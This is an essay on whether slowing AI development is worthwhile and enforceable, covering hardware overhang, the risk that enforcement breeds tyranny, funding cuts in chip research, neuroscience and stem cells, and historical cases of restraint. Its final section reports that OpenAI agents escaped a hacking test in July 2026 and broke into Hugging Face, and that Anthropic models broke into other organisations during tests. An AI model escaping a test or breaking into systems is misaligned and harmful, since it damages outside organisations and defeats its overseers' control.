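Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on how much safety research reduces risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a year of such research cuts all later risks by nearly two-thirds. At that rate, waiting one year would lower a 10 per cent step risk to under 4 per cent, which would easily justify the delay. But the rate comes from a judgement about risk, and nobody has measured it.

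A pause also has a greater downside if it starts after developers have built dangerous AI systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that a pause stops the risk from new advances but not the risk from existing systems, although the risk from existing systems falls as safety knowledge grows.

A general slowdown does worse in this calculation than an equally long limit on AI, because it also delays vaccines and other ways of lowering the background risk. Even a limit on AI alone has some downside, because more capable AI could help lower that risk.

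### Hardware overhang

A pause may also be less useful than its length suggests if it ends in a sudden jump in capabilities. If developers stop training larger models while chipmakers keep improving their chips, a hardware overhang builds up, meaning that more computing power is available than current software uses. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the same money would buy a training run 16 times as large after a ten-year pause. Capabilities that might otherwise have arrived in several steps would then arrive in one, giving people less chance to learn from each.

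Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, replies that continued progress makes later advances more gradual only if dangerous AI arrives after developers have reached the limit of what they can spend on training runs. Developers enlarge these runs by spending more money and by buying more efficient chips. While they can still spend much more, a jump is possible with or without a pause, and faster progress mainly brings the danger closer. Gloor thinks nobody should be confident that dangerous AI will take that long to arrive. He adds that slowing too late would be irrecoverable, whereas slowing too early might still turn out well.

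Gloor also considers a case for having gone faster. If somebody had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, many years earlier, AI would now be more capable, but alignment researchers would also have had a useful system to study for much longer. People might plausibly prefer that world. Gloor doubts that the same reasoning applies now, because GPT-3 was unusually informative and the next increases in spending might lead straight to dangerous AI.

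People who favour stopping AI also doubt that racing would keep progress gradual. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs might soon follow. If training a model takes more computing power than running it, the chips used for training could also run many copies once training ends. Developers would then face an overhang even if they had never paused, which seriously weakens the case for racing.

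The article adds that nobody learns how to make AIs care about what their designers want by building more of them sooner. It also accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of hypocrisy for using the overhang argument to defend rapid progress in 2023 and then rushing to build far more hardware. His conduct is a reason to doubt his motives, but it doesn't refute the overhang argument.

Slowing hardware progress during the ten-year pause would make the jump smaller. If computing power per dollar doubled only once in that time, the same money would buy a training run twice as large instead of 16 times as large. Hardware overhang is therefore an objection to pausing AI alone and a reason to slow chip progress too, as the draft treaty on the same website would do. Even then, developers could make a sudden jump if researchers kept improving algorithms.

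Governments could also end a pause more gradually. Gloor suggests limits that rise over time and a commission of experts that could authorise larger training runs it considered safe. That would spread the jump over several steps, provided no government or company broke the limits and used all the accumulated hardware at once.

### The powers needed to enforce a slowdown

An authority that could stop anyone in the world from training a powerful AI would be very powerful, and critics fear that someone would use that power to establish a permanent tyranny, which Ord calls a "world in chains". Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* describes this as a global regime that keeps absolute control through surveillance and indoctrination and ends human potential much as extinction would. Enforcing a slowdown might therefore only replace one existential risk with another.

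One critic, who advised the American government on chip export controls, thinks that drastic limits on the world's computing power would probably be more dangerous than the AI they were meant to prevent. Whoever administered the limits would have severe powers over an extremely important resource and could use them to stay in office. The critic considers this especially likely while democracy is weakening in many countries.

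The same critic rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium, because inspectors can guard nuclear fuel without watching everyone who uses a light bulb. The critic spent months looking for a way to identify only the very dangerous uses of AI chips without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. But the critic supports some export controls and checks on customers, so the objection is to severe limits and not to every targeted restriction.

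Advocates of strict limits, such as Scher and colleagues, reply that unrestricted AI could concentrate power even more. Gloor argues that if badly designed restrictions failed to prevent a disaster, the outcome would probably have been no better without them. This addresses the worry that restrictions might fail, but not the worry that someone could successfully abuse them.

A broad slowdown can sometimes threaten liberty less than a narrow one. A government can withdraw its subsidies for chip research without watching anybody, but it needs informants, searches and interviews with scientists to find every hidden cluster of chips or enforce a ban on algorithm research.

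The danger of tyranny also affects whether a delay would reduce overall risk. Suppose that enforcing the delay adds a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny to the background risk of 0.2 per cent, and that tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The cumulative risk over a 25-year delay is then 7.2 per cent instead of 4.9 per cent, and the delay has to cut a step risk of 10 per cent to below 3 per cent to be worthwhile. A shorter slowdown would add less risk, but only if the people in charge gave up their powers when it ended. However, an uncontrolled race might also end in tyranny. Advocates of delay can count that chance as part of the step risk, and a delay that lowered it would be easier to justify.

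## Whether progress continues when research money is withdrawn

The simplest way for a government to slow research is to stop paying for it. People who think commercial incentives would defeat a slowdown expect companies to pay instead. That is plausible where companies already pay for most of the research, and less plausible where the results are hard to sell. Chip research is close to the first case, and neuroscience is close to the second.

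### Who pays

American chip companies spent a record $76.8 billion on research and development in 2025, about 18 per cent of their sales, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026), by LaRocca of the Semiconductor Industry Association. Worldwide figures are older. TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) puts Intel's $16 billion at 16 per cent of the industry's research spending in 2023, which implies a total of about $100 billion.

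Chipmakers are also equipping factories at a record pace. SEMI, an association of electronics manufacturers, counted $135 billion in equipment sales for 2025. SEMI (2026) reports that sales reached $40.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than a year earlier.

By August 2026, the US Commerce Department had awarded chip manufacturing incentives to 49 projects at 24 companies, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). Without these incentives, companies would pay more to build chip factories in the United States, but they would still have their own research budgets and the same reasons to spend them.

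Neuroscience depends much more on governments. Its main public funder in the United States is the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH pays for medical research of every kind and had $47.0 billion in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Ten of its institutes and centres run the BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for mapping the brain and recording its activity.

| Spending | Amount | Source of the money |
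|---|---|---|
| Research by American chip companies, 2025 | $76.8 billion | Mostly the companies |
| Chip-making equipment worldwide, 2025 | $135 billion | Chipmakers, some with subsidies |
| AI data centres worldwide, through 2028 (forecast) | Over $4 trillion | Industry and governments |
| All NIH programmes, 2025 | $47.0 billion | American government |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2025 | $321 million | American government |

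American chip companies spend as much on research in a day and a half as the BRAIN Initiative received in all of 2025. Drug companies and makers of brain-computer interfaces also fund neuroscience, but their strongest incentive is to fund treatments and devices they can sell. A complete map of a brain's cells would help all of them, so each has an incentive to let someone else pay for it.

### Chips need more researchers every year

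Private money has kept Moore's law going only because companies have kept spending more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the density of transistors on chips has grown by a steady 35 per cent a year since 1971, doubling every two years. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing the relevant research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the earnings of highly educated workers. This "effective" number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since density did not grow any faster, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by about 6.8 per cent a year.

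The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which spending is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 per cent by 2010, so its later research may have had largely to do with things other than denser chips. When Bloom and colleagues weight each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, research effort rises only eightfold and productivity falls by 4.8 per cent a year. With a broader count, effort rises 26-fold and productivity falls by 7.6 per cent a year. They also warn that the rise would be exaggerated if they had missed some early research, although they included companies that few people now remember.

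If the number of chip researchers stayed constant and their productivity kept falling by 6.8 per cent a year, the growth rate of transistor density would halve in about ten years. Density would then double every four years instead of every two. But chips would fall behind the old trend slowly at first. After ten years, density would have risen about 13-fold instead of 33-fold, which would put it only 2.7 years behind.

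This calculation assumes that productivity falls with time whatever researchers do. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it may instead fall because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If so, slower progress would also slow the fall in productivity, and the growth rate would take almost 15 years to halve.

| Years after the workforce stops growing | Growth rate if productivity falls with time | Years behind the old trend | Growth rate if productivity falls with progress | Years behind the old trend |
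|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.7 per cent | 2.7 | 20.8 per cent | 2.4 |
| 20 | 9.0 per cent | 9.1 | 14.8 per cent | 7.4 |
| 30 | 4.6 per cent | 17.2 | 11.5 per cent | 13.6 |

Freezing the workforce would therefore do little about a danger expected within ten years, but much more about one expected in thirty. Slowing progress sooner would require shrinking the workforce. Halving it at the start would put chips about six years behind after ten years, if research productivity fell over time. The effect would be smaller if researchers often duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues test their results with a formula that allows for duplication, in which losing half the researchers lowers the growth rate by about 40 per cent.

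Governments could not cause such a freeze just by withdrawing their own money, because companies pay most of the researchers. They would have to tax or limit company research, which has been growing. NCSES, the American government's statistical agency for science, found that research spending by semiconductor manufacturers in the United States grew by 22.8 per cent in 2020 and 9.8 per cent in 2021, not adjusted for wages. Still, a research effort that has to double every decade is easier to disrupt than one that can stay the same size, and the need to keep doubling adds to the pressure that Branwen saw in the rising cost of fabs.

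Public research may also matter more to chips than one would infer from company budgets. Bloom and colleagues point out that a discovery in a different branch of materials science can improve semiconductors. If a government stopped funding that research, chip progress might slow years later even if companies spent as much as before.

### Are ideas really harder to find?

Newer research casts doubt on Bloom and colleagues' general conclusion. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who used census data on American firms and their patents. They found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 per cent since 1977. The data vary too much to establish a real increase, but they show no sign of the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues would predict. Fort and colleagues also found about three times as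 many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

The article concludes that researchers are as inventive as ever, but that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. For example, a better seed doesn't raise crop yields if farmers don't plant it. This explanation works less well for chips, because the transistors on a chip can be counted directly, and a company can make dense chips without selling many. Patents could also have become easier to obtain without chips becoming easier to improve.

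The disagreement is mainly about what the data mean. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable agreement that, on some measures, constant research effort does not produce constant growth. For someone who wants to slow progress in chips, it hardly matters whether people attribute this to ideas or to something else, as long as progress slows when the effort stops growing.

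The pattern also appears outside computing. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the whole American economy has fallen by more than 5 per cent a year since the 1930s. If that decline continued and the number of researchers stayed constant, the rate of technological growth would halve in about 14 years. A general slowdown might then require only that research stop growing, though somebody would have to restrain companies as well as public funders.

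### The slowdown in AI computing that CSET expected

Even a large slowdown in chip research might have a limited effect on AI, because companies can buy more chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest AI models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as a leading model of 2012. That is about 19 doublings in eight years, of which Moore's law would account for only four. Developers got the rest mainly by using more chips, running them for longer and choosing chips better suited to AI.

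In 2022, CSET forecast that this growth would soon slow and might already be slowing. Training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and very large models caused congestion in the data passing between processors. CSET did not expect developers to overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the pace. It thought further progress would require shifting some of the focus from increasing computing power to better algorithms, better hardware and more specialised applications.

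Investors instead put far more money into computing. LaRocca reports that worldwide chip sales reached $795.6 billion in 2025 and that an industry statistics body expects $1.5 trillion in 2026. His association and the consultancy Deloitte forecast more than $4 trillion of investment in AI data centres through 2028, including up to $2.8 trillion for semiconductors. These are an industry's figures about its own prospects, and much of the money has yet to be spent, but they count against the idea that cost would push developers away from computing power.

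CSET may still have been right about the growth rate. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in the largest models grew more than fivefold each year, whereas chip sales are expected to nearly double in 2026. Even record spending might not sustain the earlier pace. The forecast's assumption that the cost would discourage investors is more doubtful. Because companies expected large profits, rising costs attracted more private money, as the argument from commercial incentives would predict. The high cost of AI today is therefore weak evidence that it will become too expensive to continue.

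### The BRAIN Initiative after 2023

The NIH BRAIN Initiative's budget fell from $680 million to $402 million in 2024, a cut of about 40 per cent, according to The Transmitter's *Future of BRAIN Initiative funding remains unclear* (2024). This happened without anyone deciding that neuroscience should slow down. The initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains that its money comes partly from the regular budgets of the institutes that run it and partly from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set varying annual amounts until 2026. The scheduled amount fell in 2024, and Congress did not make up the difference.

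The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding* reports that the BRAIN Initiative kept paying for existing grants but cancelled several planned rounds of new ones. Its budget then fell again, to $321 million in 2025. IOCDF's *FY26 BRAIN Sign On Letter* (2025) says that half of all proposals received funding in 2024 and that fewer than a fifth would in 2025. The second figure is a forecast by people seeking more money, but one would expect a sharp fall when existing grants are paid first from a shrinking budget.

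Neither figure measures how fast neuroscientists mapped brains. A laboratory with a five-year grant can keep publishing for years after the programme stops accepting new projects. A commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* objected that the cuts came just as the initiative was having its biggest successes. Money spent before the cuts had largely paid for those successes, so any slowing of brain mapping would probably appear several years later.

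A higher scheduled payment from the Cures Act and a small increase in regular funding would then partly restore the budget, to $429 million for 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill*. But the Cures Act provides nothing after that year, and without it the programme would have about $234 million. Its supporters asked Congress for nearly $500 million, as The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports. This suggests they did not expect companies to replace the money.

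Slowing a publicly funded field is therefore quite feasible, at least in one country, since Congress cut this programme deeply by letting a funding schedule run to its end. It is much less clear that slowing neuroscience would make anyone safer, given the doubts about brain emulation.

### American limits on stem-cell funding

The best evidence on what scientists do when a government restricts money for their field comes from research on human embryonic stem cells. In August 2001, President George W. Bush's administration allowed federal funding for this research for the first time, but only for work on cell lines that already existed. Many scientists had expected better terms and thought newer lines were more promising. The policy did not ban the experiments, so anyone with other funds could continue.

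*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting how often later papers by American and foreign authors cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy. Papers that cite earlier work usually build on it, so the counts are a rough measure of research in the field.

American science might have been losing ground to other countries anyway, so Furman and colleagues made the same comparison for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American researchers had pioneered both RNA interference and stem-cell research in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells, and scientists could not easily move between the two fields. If the American share fell more in stem-cell research than in RNA interference, the policy was probably the cause.

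American output was about 51 per cent lower than expected in 2001, 59 per cent lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent lower on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant. If each year counts equally, the shortfalls add up to nearly three years' worth of expected American output.

The world as a whole lost less. Before the policy, American and foreign authors cited the original papers about equally often. If the policy did not affect foreign research, the world lost about a year and a half's worth of research over the seven years. If foreign researchers took up work that Americans had dropped, part of the measured gap was a foreign gain, and the world lost less than that.

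The recovery came from researchers at the top 25 American universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. Researchers at the top universities recovered almost completely, and Furman and colleagues attribute this to the researchers finding other sources of money. Americans with foreign partners lost less ground than those who worked only with other Americans. Some states later funded the research, but little of that money had arrived when the recovery began.

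Citations to older papers cannot reveal entirely new lines of research, so the study may have missed some of what Americans did instead. The result also depends on the comparison used. Compared with other stem-cell research, American work on human embryonic cells fell clearly behind only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues trust that comparison less because many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell and the policy probably affected them all.

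They also chose a case where scientists were likely to find a way around the restriction. They expect such workarounds to be most common when a field is exciting, other money is available and scientists reject the reason for the policy. AI clearly meets the first two conditions, with far more private money than stem-cell research ever had. It meets the third less fully, since some of the industry's employees support pacing AI development. Even so, a restriction on public money alone would probably delay AI less than the 2001 policy delayed stem-cell research.

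### A smaller National Institutes of Health

The American government considered withdrawing much more research money in 2025. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, describes a proposal to cut NIH funding by 40 per cent, from roughly $48 billion to about $27 billion. By May 2025, the government had reportedly terminated more than 2,100 NIH grants, worth about $9.5 billion. Universities paused hiring, delayed clinical trials, and shrank or closed laboratories.

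Congress did not adopt the proposed cut. The Congressional Research Service says NIH funding for 2025 stayed mostly at the previous year's level, and the main exception was a $280 million decrease for precision medicine and brain research. The spending bill for 2026 raised NIH funding slightly, although one critic told The Transmitter that it would not prevent the kind of chaos seen in 2025. Research was therefore severely disrupted even though the budget did not fall by 40 per cent, and most of the effects on discovery will take years to appear.

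Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li, Bhaven Sampat and Matthew Clancy estimated which new drugs a permanently smaller NIH might have affected. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used reviewers' scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40 per cent of grants awarded between 1980 and 2007, and assumed that a smaller NIH would not have funded them. More than half of the drugs approved since 2000 were linked to these grants, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

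The finding is evidence against the idea that an agency can cut its weakest projects and lose little. But a drug linked to the research might have appeared without it, because another funder could have paid for the same work or the drug's developers could have found a different route. The study therefore does not show how many drugs would have been lost or how long others would have been delayed. A real cut might also do more damage than the hypothetical one in the study, because officials would not have to spare the grants that reviewers rated highest.

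Cutler and Glaeser (2025), in *Cutting the NIH*, call the cuts an $8 trillion health care catastrophe. Both are Harvard economists, and they disclosed that Harvard receives NIH money and that Cutler has received NIH grants himself. Even if their estimate is right, it measures only the cost of the cuts. Someone who wants to delay a dangerous technology also needs to know how long a funding cut would delay it.

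No study has observed a deliberate, worldwide withdrawal of money from a field. The stem-cell policy left foreign laboratories free to continue, the BRAIN Initiative is a single American programme, and the 40 per cent cut to past grants was hypothetical. If every government withdrew its money at once, scientists could no longer rely on publicly funded partners abroad, so output might fall further and recover more slowly than it did after 2001. Companies and charities could still fund research, and the recovery at leading universities suggests that well-connected laboratories would get that money first.

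Withdrawing research money would affect safety differently depending on which research lost funding. Public money pays for much of the work that leads to vaccines and drugs, while companies pay for most of the chips and data centres behind advanced AI. A government that cut its research budget to slow technology in general would probably delay protective medicines well before it delayed AI, which is the opposite of the aim of differential technological development.

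## Whether valuable technologies have been held back

Other people may still pay for research when a government stops funding it, so a harder test of the argument from commercial incentives is whether people have left alone technologies that would have brought somebody money or power. Grace thinks this is common. She says worries about safety or ethics have slowed fracking, geoengineering, human cloning, new recreational drugs and a great deal of medical research, among other technologies. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year.

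Grace guessed what each technology would have been worth. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, has since looked for firmer cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which somebody might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. A company that drops a product for fear of losing its own money does not count.

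### What three refusals cost

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on case studies by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger, including one on a form of geoengineering that would spread particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. This might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth of that. Yet climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments, and opponents then cite the lack of evidence that it is safe. For decades, most climate scientists avoided the subject. After Paul Crutzen, an eminent climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

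Another case study covers human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from the delay at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives, though Korzekwa more cautiously puts it at many thousands of lives. Ethics boards have little reason to approve such trials, because people blame them for approving a trial that goes wrong but rarely for blocking one that would have saved lives.

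Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone in these cases could have profited from the value. Pfizer would not obviously have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier, since demand was not changing that fast. He cannot say whether the temptation was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion. He also compared these sums with spending on AI, which was then about $100 billion a year. That comparison is now out of date, since forecasts of investment in AI data centres run to trillions.

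### Six cases

The table lists nuclear power, Heninger's third case study, and five other cases that people often cite in arguments about slowing technology.

| Case | Who restricted what | How long | Value forgone | What ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Some months of research, before an industry existed | Scientists agreed on safety rules and resumed |
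| Heritable editing of human embryos | Dozens of governments forbid pregnancies from edited embryos | Since the 1990s in parts of Europe, and still in force | Unclear, because embryo screening prevents many of the same diseases | Criminal law and stigma sustain it |
| Gain-of-function virus research | The US government stopped funding some experiments | October 2014 to December 2017 | Scientific knowledge of disputed use | A new review procedure replaced the pause |
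| Nuclear power | Some countries banned plants, and others made them very costly | From 1964 onwards, varying by country | Between $1 billion and tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands of lives | Accidents, local opposition and rising costs sustain it |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Governments blocked new approvals and later banned planting | 1998 to 2004 for approvals; many planting bans remain | Cheaper pest control for farmers | New labelling rules ended the block; public distrust sustains the bans |
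| Strong encryption | The US government limited exports | Until January 2000 | Foreign sales by American software firms | Free software, lawsuits and lobbying ended it |

### Restraint by scientists

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Scientists generally complied. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the risk. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976 for research it funded, and relaxed them within a few years as the feared harms did not appear.

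Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop research quickly without a law, but weak evidence that they would do so when money is at stake, because nobody was yet selling anything made by gene splicing. The rules came under strain as soon as there was a valuable product to compete for. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the clones and repeated the work.

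The restraint on embryo editing has lasted much longer. Changes to an embryo's genes, including mistakes, pass to any descendants. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a year later a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace finds it notable that countries have left this technology alone without any explicit agreement, although it might make them more competitive. But a country would wait at least a generation for the advantage, and its government would be blamed for any sick children much sooner. Investors have nonetheless begun to fund research on embryo editing. In 2025, Preventive, an American start-up, said it had raised about $30 million for this work.

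Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Its supporters say it helps them recognise dangerous strains in nature, and its critics fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. After several safety lapses at American government laboratories in 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers to halt existing work voluntarily. Some projects soon received exemptions. The pause lasted just over three years. It did not bind private funders or foreign laboratories, though very few companies wanted to do these experiments. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause.

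In each of these fields, a few hundred people could determine what their colleagues considered acceptable. Korzekwa thinks scientists have the most influence at this early stage, as Crutzen's effect on geoengineering suggests. He doubts that a taboo would work as well in AI, where a great many researchers have already invested their careers.

### Nuclear plants and modified crops

Nuclear power was already a large industry when restraint began. Local opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, and the opposition later became national. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and shut the last three in April 2023.

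According to Korzekwa, safety oversight made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build, though the country never banned them. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. Then costs began to rise. Builders put up fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, so they learned less about building cheaply and safely, and the high cost discouraged further plants. If each doubling cut costs by 20 per cent, for example, an industry that stopped after two doublings would have costs about 2.4 times as high as one that reached six.

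Restricting the use of a technology can therefore slow its development. Korzekwa is very uncertain how far this applies to AI, because a company might develop a dangerous system while selling very little. He also notes that the harm from nuclear waste grows roughly with the number of plants, so even partial limits on building them are useful. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as effective as it has been with nuclear power would still be inadequate.

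European governments held back genetically modified crops, with less obvious gains in safety. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998 and resumed in 2004, after adopting stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules. Planting hardly recovered. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation without proving that a crop is dangerous, and more than half of them did. EU farmers grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

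However, Europe kept importing modified soya to feed its livestock. Its farmers gave up some savings, but its meat producers could still buy the cheapest feed. The restraint was therefore much easier to sustain than a ban on the whole technology would have been, and it did little to slow the development of new crops in the Americas.

### The encryption failure

American export controls on encryption failed to hold back a technology that companies badly wanted to sell. The government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. In the 1990s, it readily approved only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unscrambles a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. A 128-bit key, available in products sold within the United States, has roughly 3 ×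 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995, a French researcher used spare computers to break, in eight days, a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by Netscape, then the leading web browser.

By then foreigners could easily get better encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years but brought no charges. His supporters published the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded a federal court that computer code is a form of speech. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals that faced no such limits. In January 2000, the government let firms export most consumer encryption products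 with keys of any length after a review.

Export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users. Many companies shipped weak products for years because a single version for every country was cheaper, and in 2015 researchers found websites that attackers could still trick into using the old export keys. But a determined foreign government or criminal could get strong encryption the whole time. The controls mainly delayed people who posed no threat, so the delay did little for security.

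### Guns in Japan and ships in China

In two much older cases, states supposedly gave up technologies that made them powerful. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan, which had made many firearms in the sixteenth century, largely returned to the sword under the Tokugawa shoguns. Later historians doubt this. The shoguns licensed gunmaking, domains kept their arsenals, and villagers owned many guns for scaring animals off their crops. Japan fought no major wars for two centuries, so its rulers had little reason to improve their weapons, and they bought modern ones quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

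The Ming court sent seven large fleets across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433 and then stopped. The voyages displayed the emperor's power and collected tribute, but they were enormously expensive, and many historians think officials ended them because the money was needed on the northern frontier. Chinese merchants kept trading overseas, often illegally. The end of the voyages is a poor precedent for restraint because it is not clear that the court gave up something it valued.

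### How far these cases can be trusted

Nearly all of these restrictions were targeted. Berg's group named particular experiments, and the American pause covered three kinds of virus. Bans on nuclear power came closest to a general slowdown because they stopped a whole industry, but they applied only in some countries and left other energy sources unrestricted. None of these cases involved slowing all of biology or all of physics, so they provide very little evidence about whether anyone could slow science in general.

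Encryption controls were quite narrow and failed, while opposition to nuclear power was broad and has lasted for decades, so narrow restrictions don't reliably work better than broad ones. The larger difference between the two technologies is how easily they can spread, since anyone can copy a program but nobody can build a power station in secret. Advanced AI needs large facilities, as nuclear power does, but its software spreads as easily as encryption programs. Korzekwa expects the nuclear lessons to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that inspectors can track.

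The sample is biased in at least two ways. AI Impacts looks for technologies that people did not pursue, so its collection can refute the claim that people always pursue valuable technologies but cannot show how often restraint succeeds. A list of ten successes would look the same whether governments had tried to restrain ten technologies or 100. AI Impacts also lists many plausible cases that it has not investigated, including airships, nanotechnology and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, and some of these may have been bad ideas.

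The other bias is towards technologies that had little or doubtful value to the people who held back. That describes gene splicing in 1974, gain-of-function research and probably embryo editing. Encryption was worth a lot to the companies that fought the controls, and they won. Nuclear power is the best counterexample, since replacing coal with it could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. Drug companies also spend billions on safety trials that they would presumably rather skip. Restraint is therefore possible even when a lot of money is at stake, but in both of these industries a regulator can punish anyone who breaks the rules, and customers can get electricity or older medicines from somebody else.

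Secrecy makes restraint harder when a technology offers military power. Korzekwa's best example of a government doing what nearly everyone condemned is the Soviet Union, which secretly continued its biological weapons programme after agreeing to give up such weapons. Grace mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues persuaded nuclear scientists to keep their findings out of journals in the 1940s, but they did so to slow Germany, not themselves.

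### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pledge

The temptation to press ahead is especially strong for AI companies, because they expect enormous profits and have close rivals. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than a thousand technologists signed it within days, but no leading company stopped. In May, Google said it was training its next model, Gemini. In July, Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company.

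Amodei was also sceptical of a pause, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*. He thought it would have solved nothing because the models of the time were too weak to act as independent agents. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he compared studying the dangers of those models to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

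Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in 2023, did commit the company to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on February 24, 2026 removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic dropped the pledge as the models were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter, as the argument from commercial incentives would lead one to expect.

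By June, Anthropic was offering to slow down only if every rival did too, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. A report summarised by Fudan University also found little use in stopping alone, and proposed a joint pause by leading laboratories in several countries, subject to verification.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They carried out about 17,600 operations there, and CzechCrunch reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. The same month, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking for ways for companies and countries to slow down together, since each was under intense pressure not to slow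 down alone.

Several companies nevertheless did so that summer. By August 19, development of the leading models had become so quiet that Siegler compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). He noted, however, that the companies had not formally agreed to stop overtaking one another.

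| What the company held back | How long | What triggered it | What it went on selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August; its largest planned run waited until August 28 | The Hugging Face attack and fears about the next model's hacking skills | Its older models, then GPT-6 Astra from September 3 |
| Anthropic: its riskier training environments and outside tests of hacking | Several weeks in the summer | Its models had broken into other organisations during tests | Its Claude models, with Opus 5.5 from September 22 |
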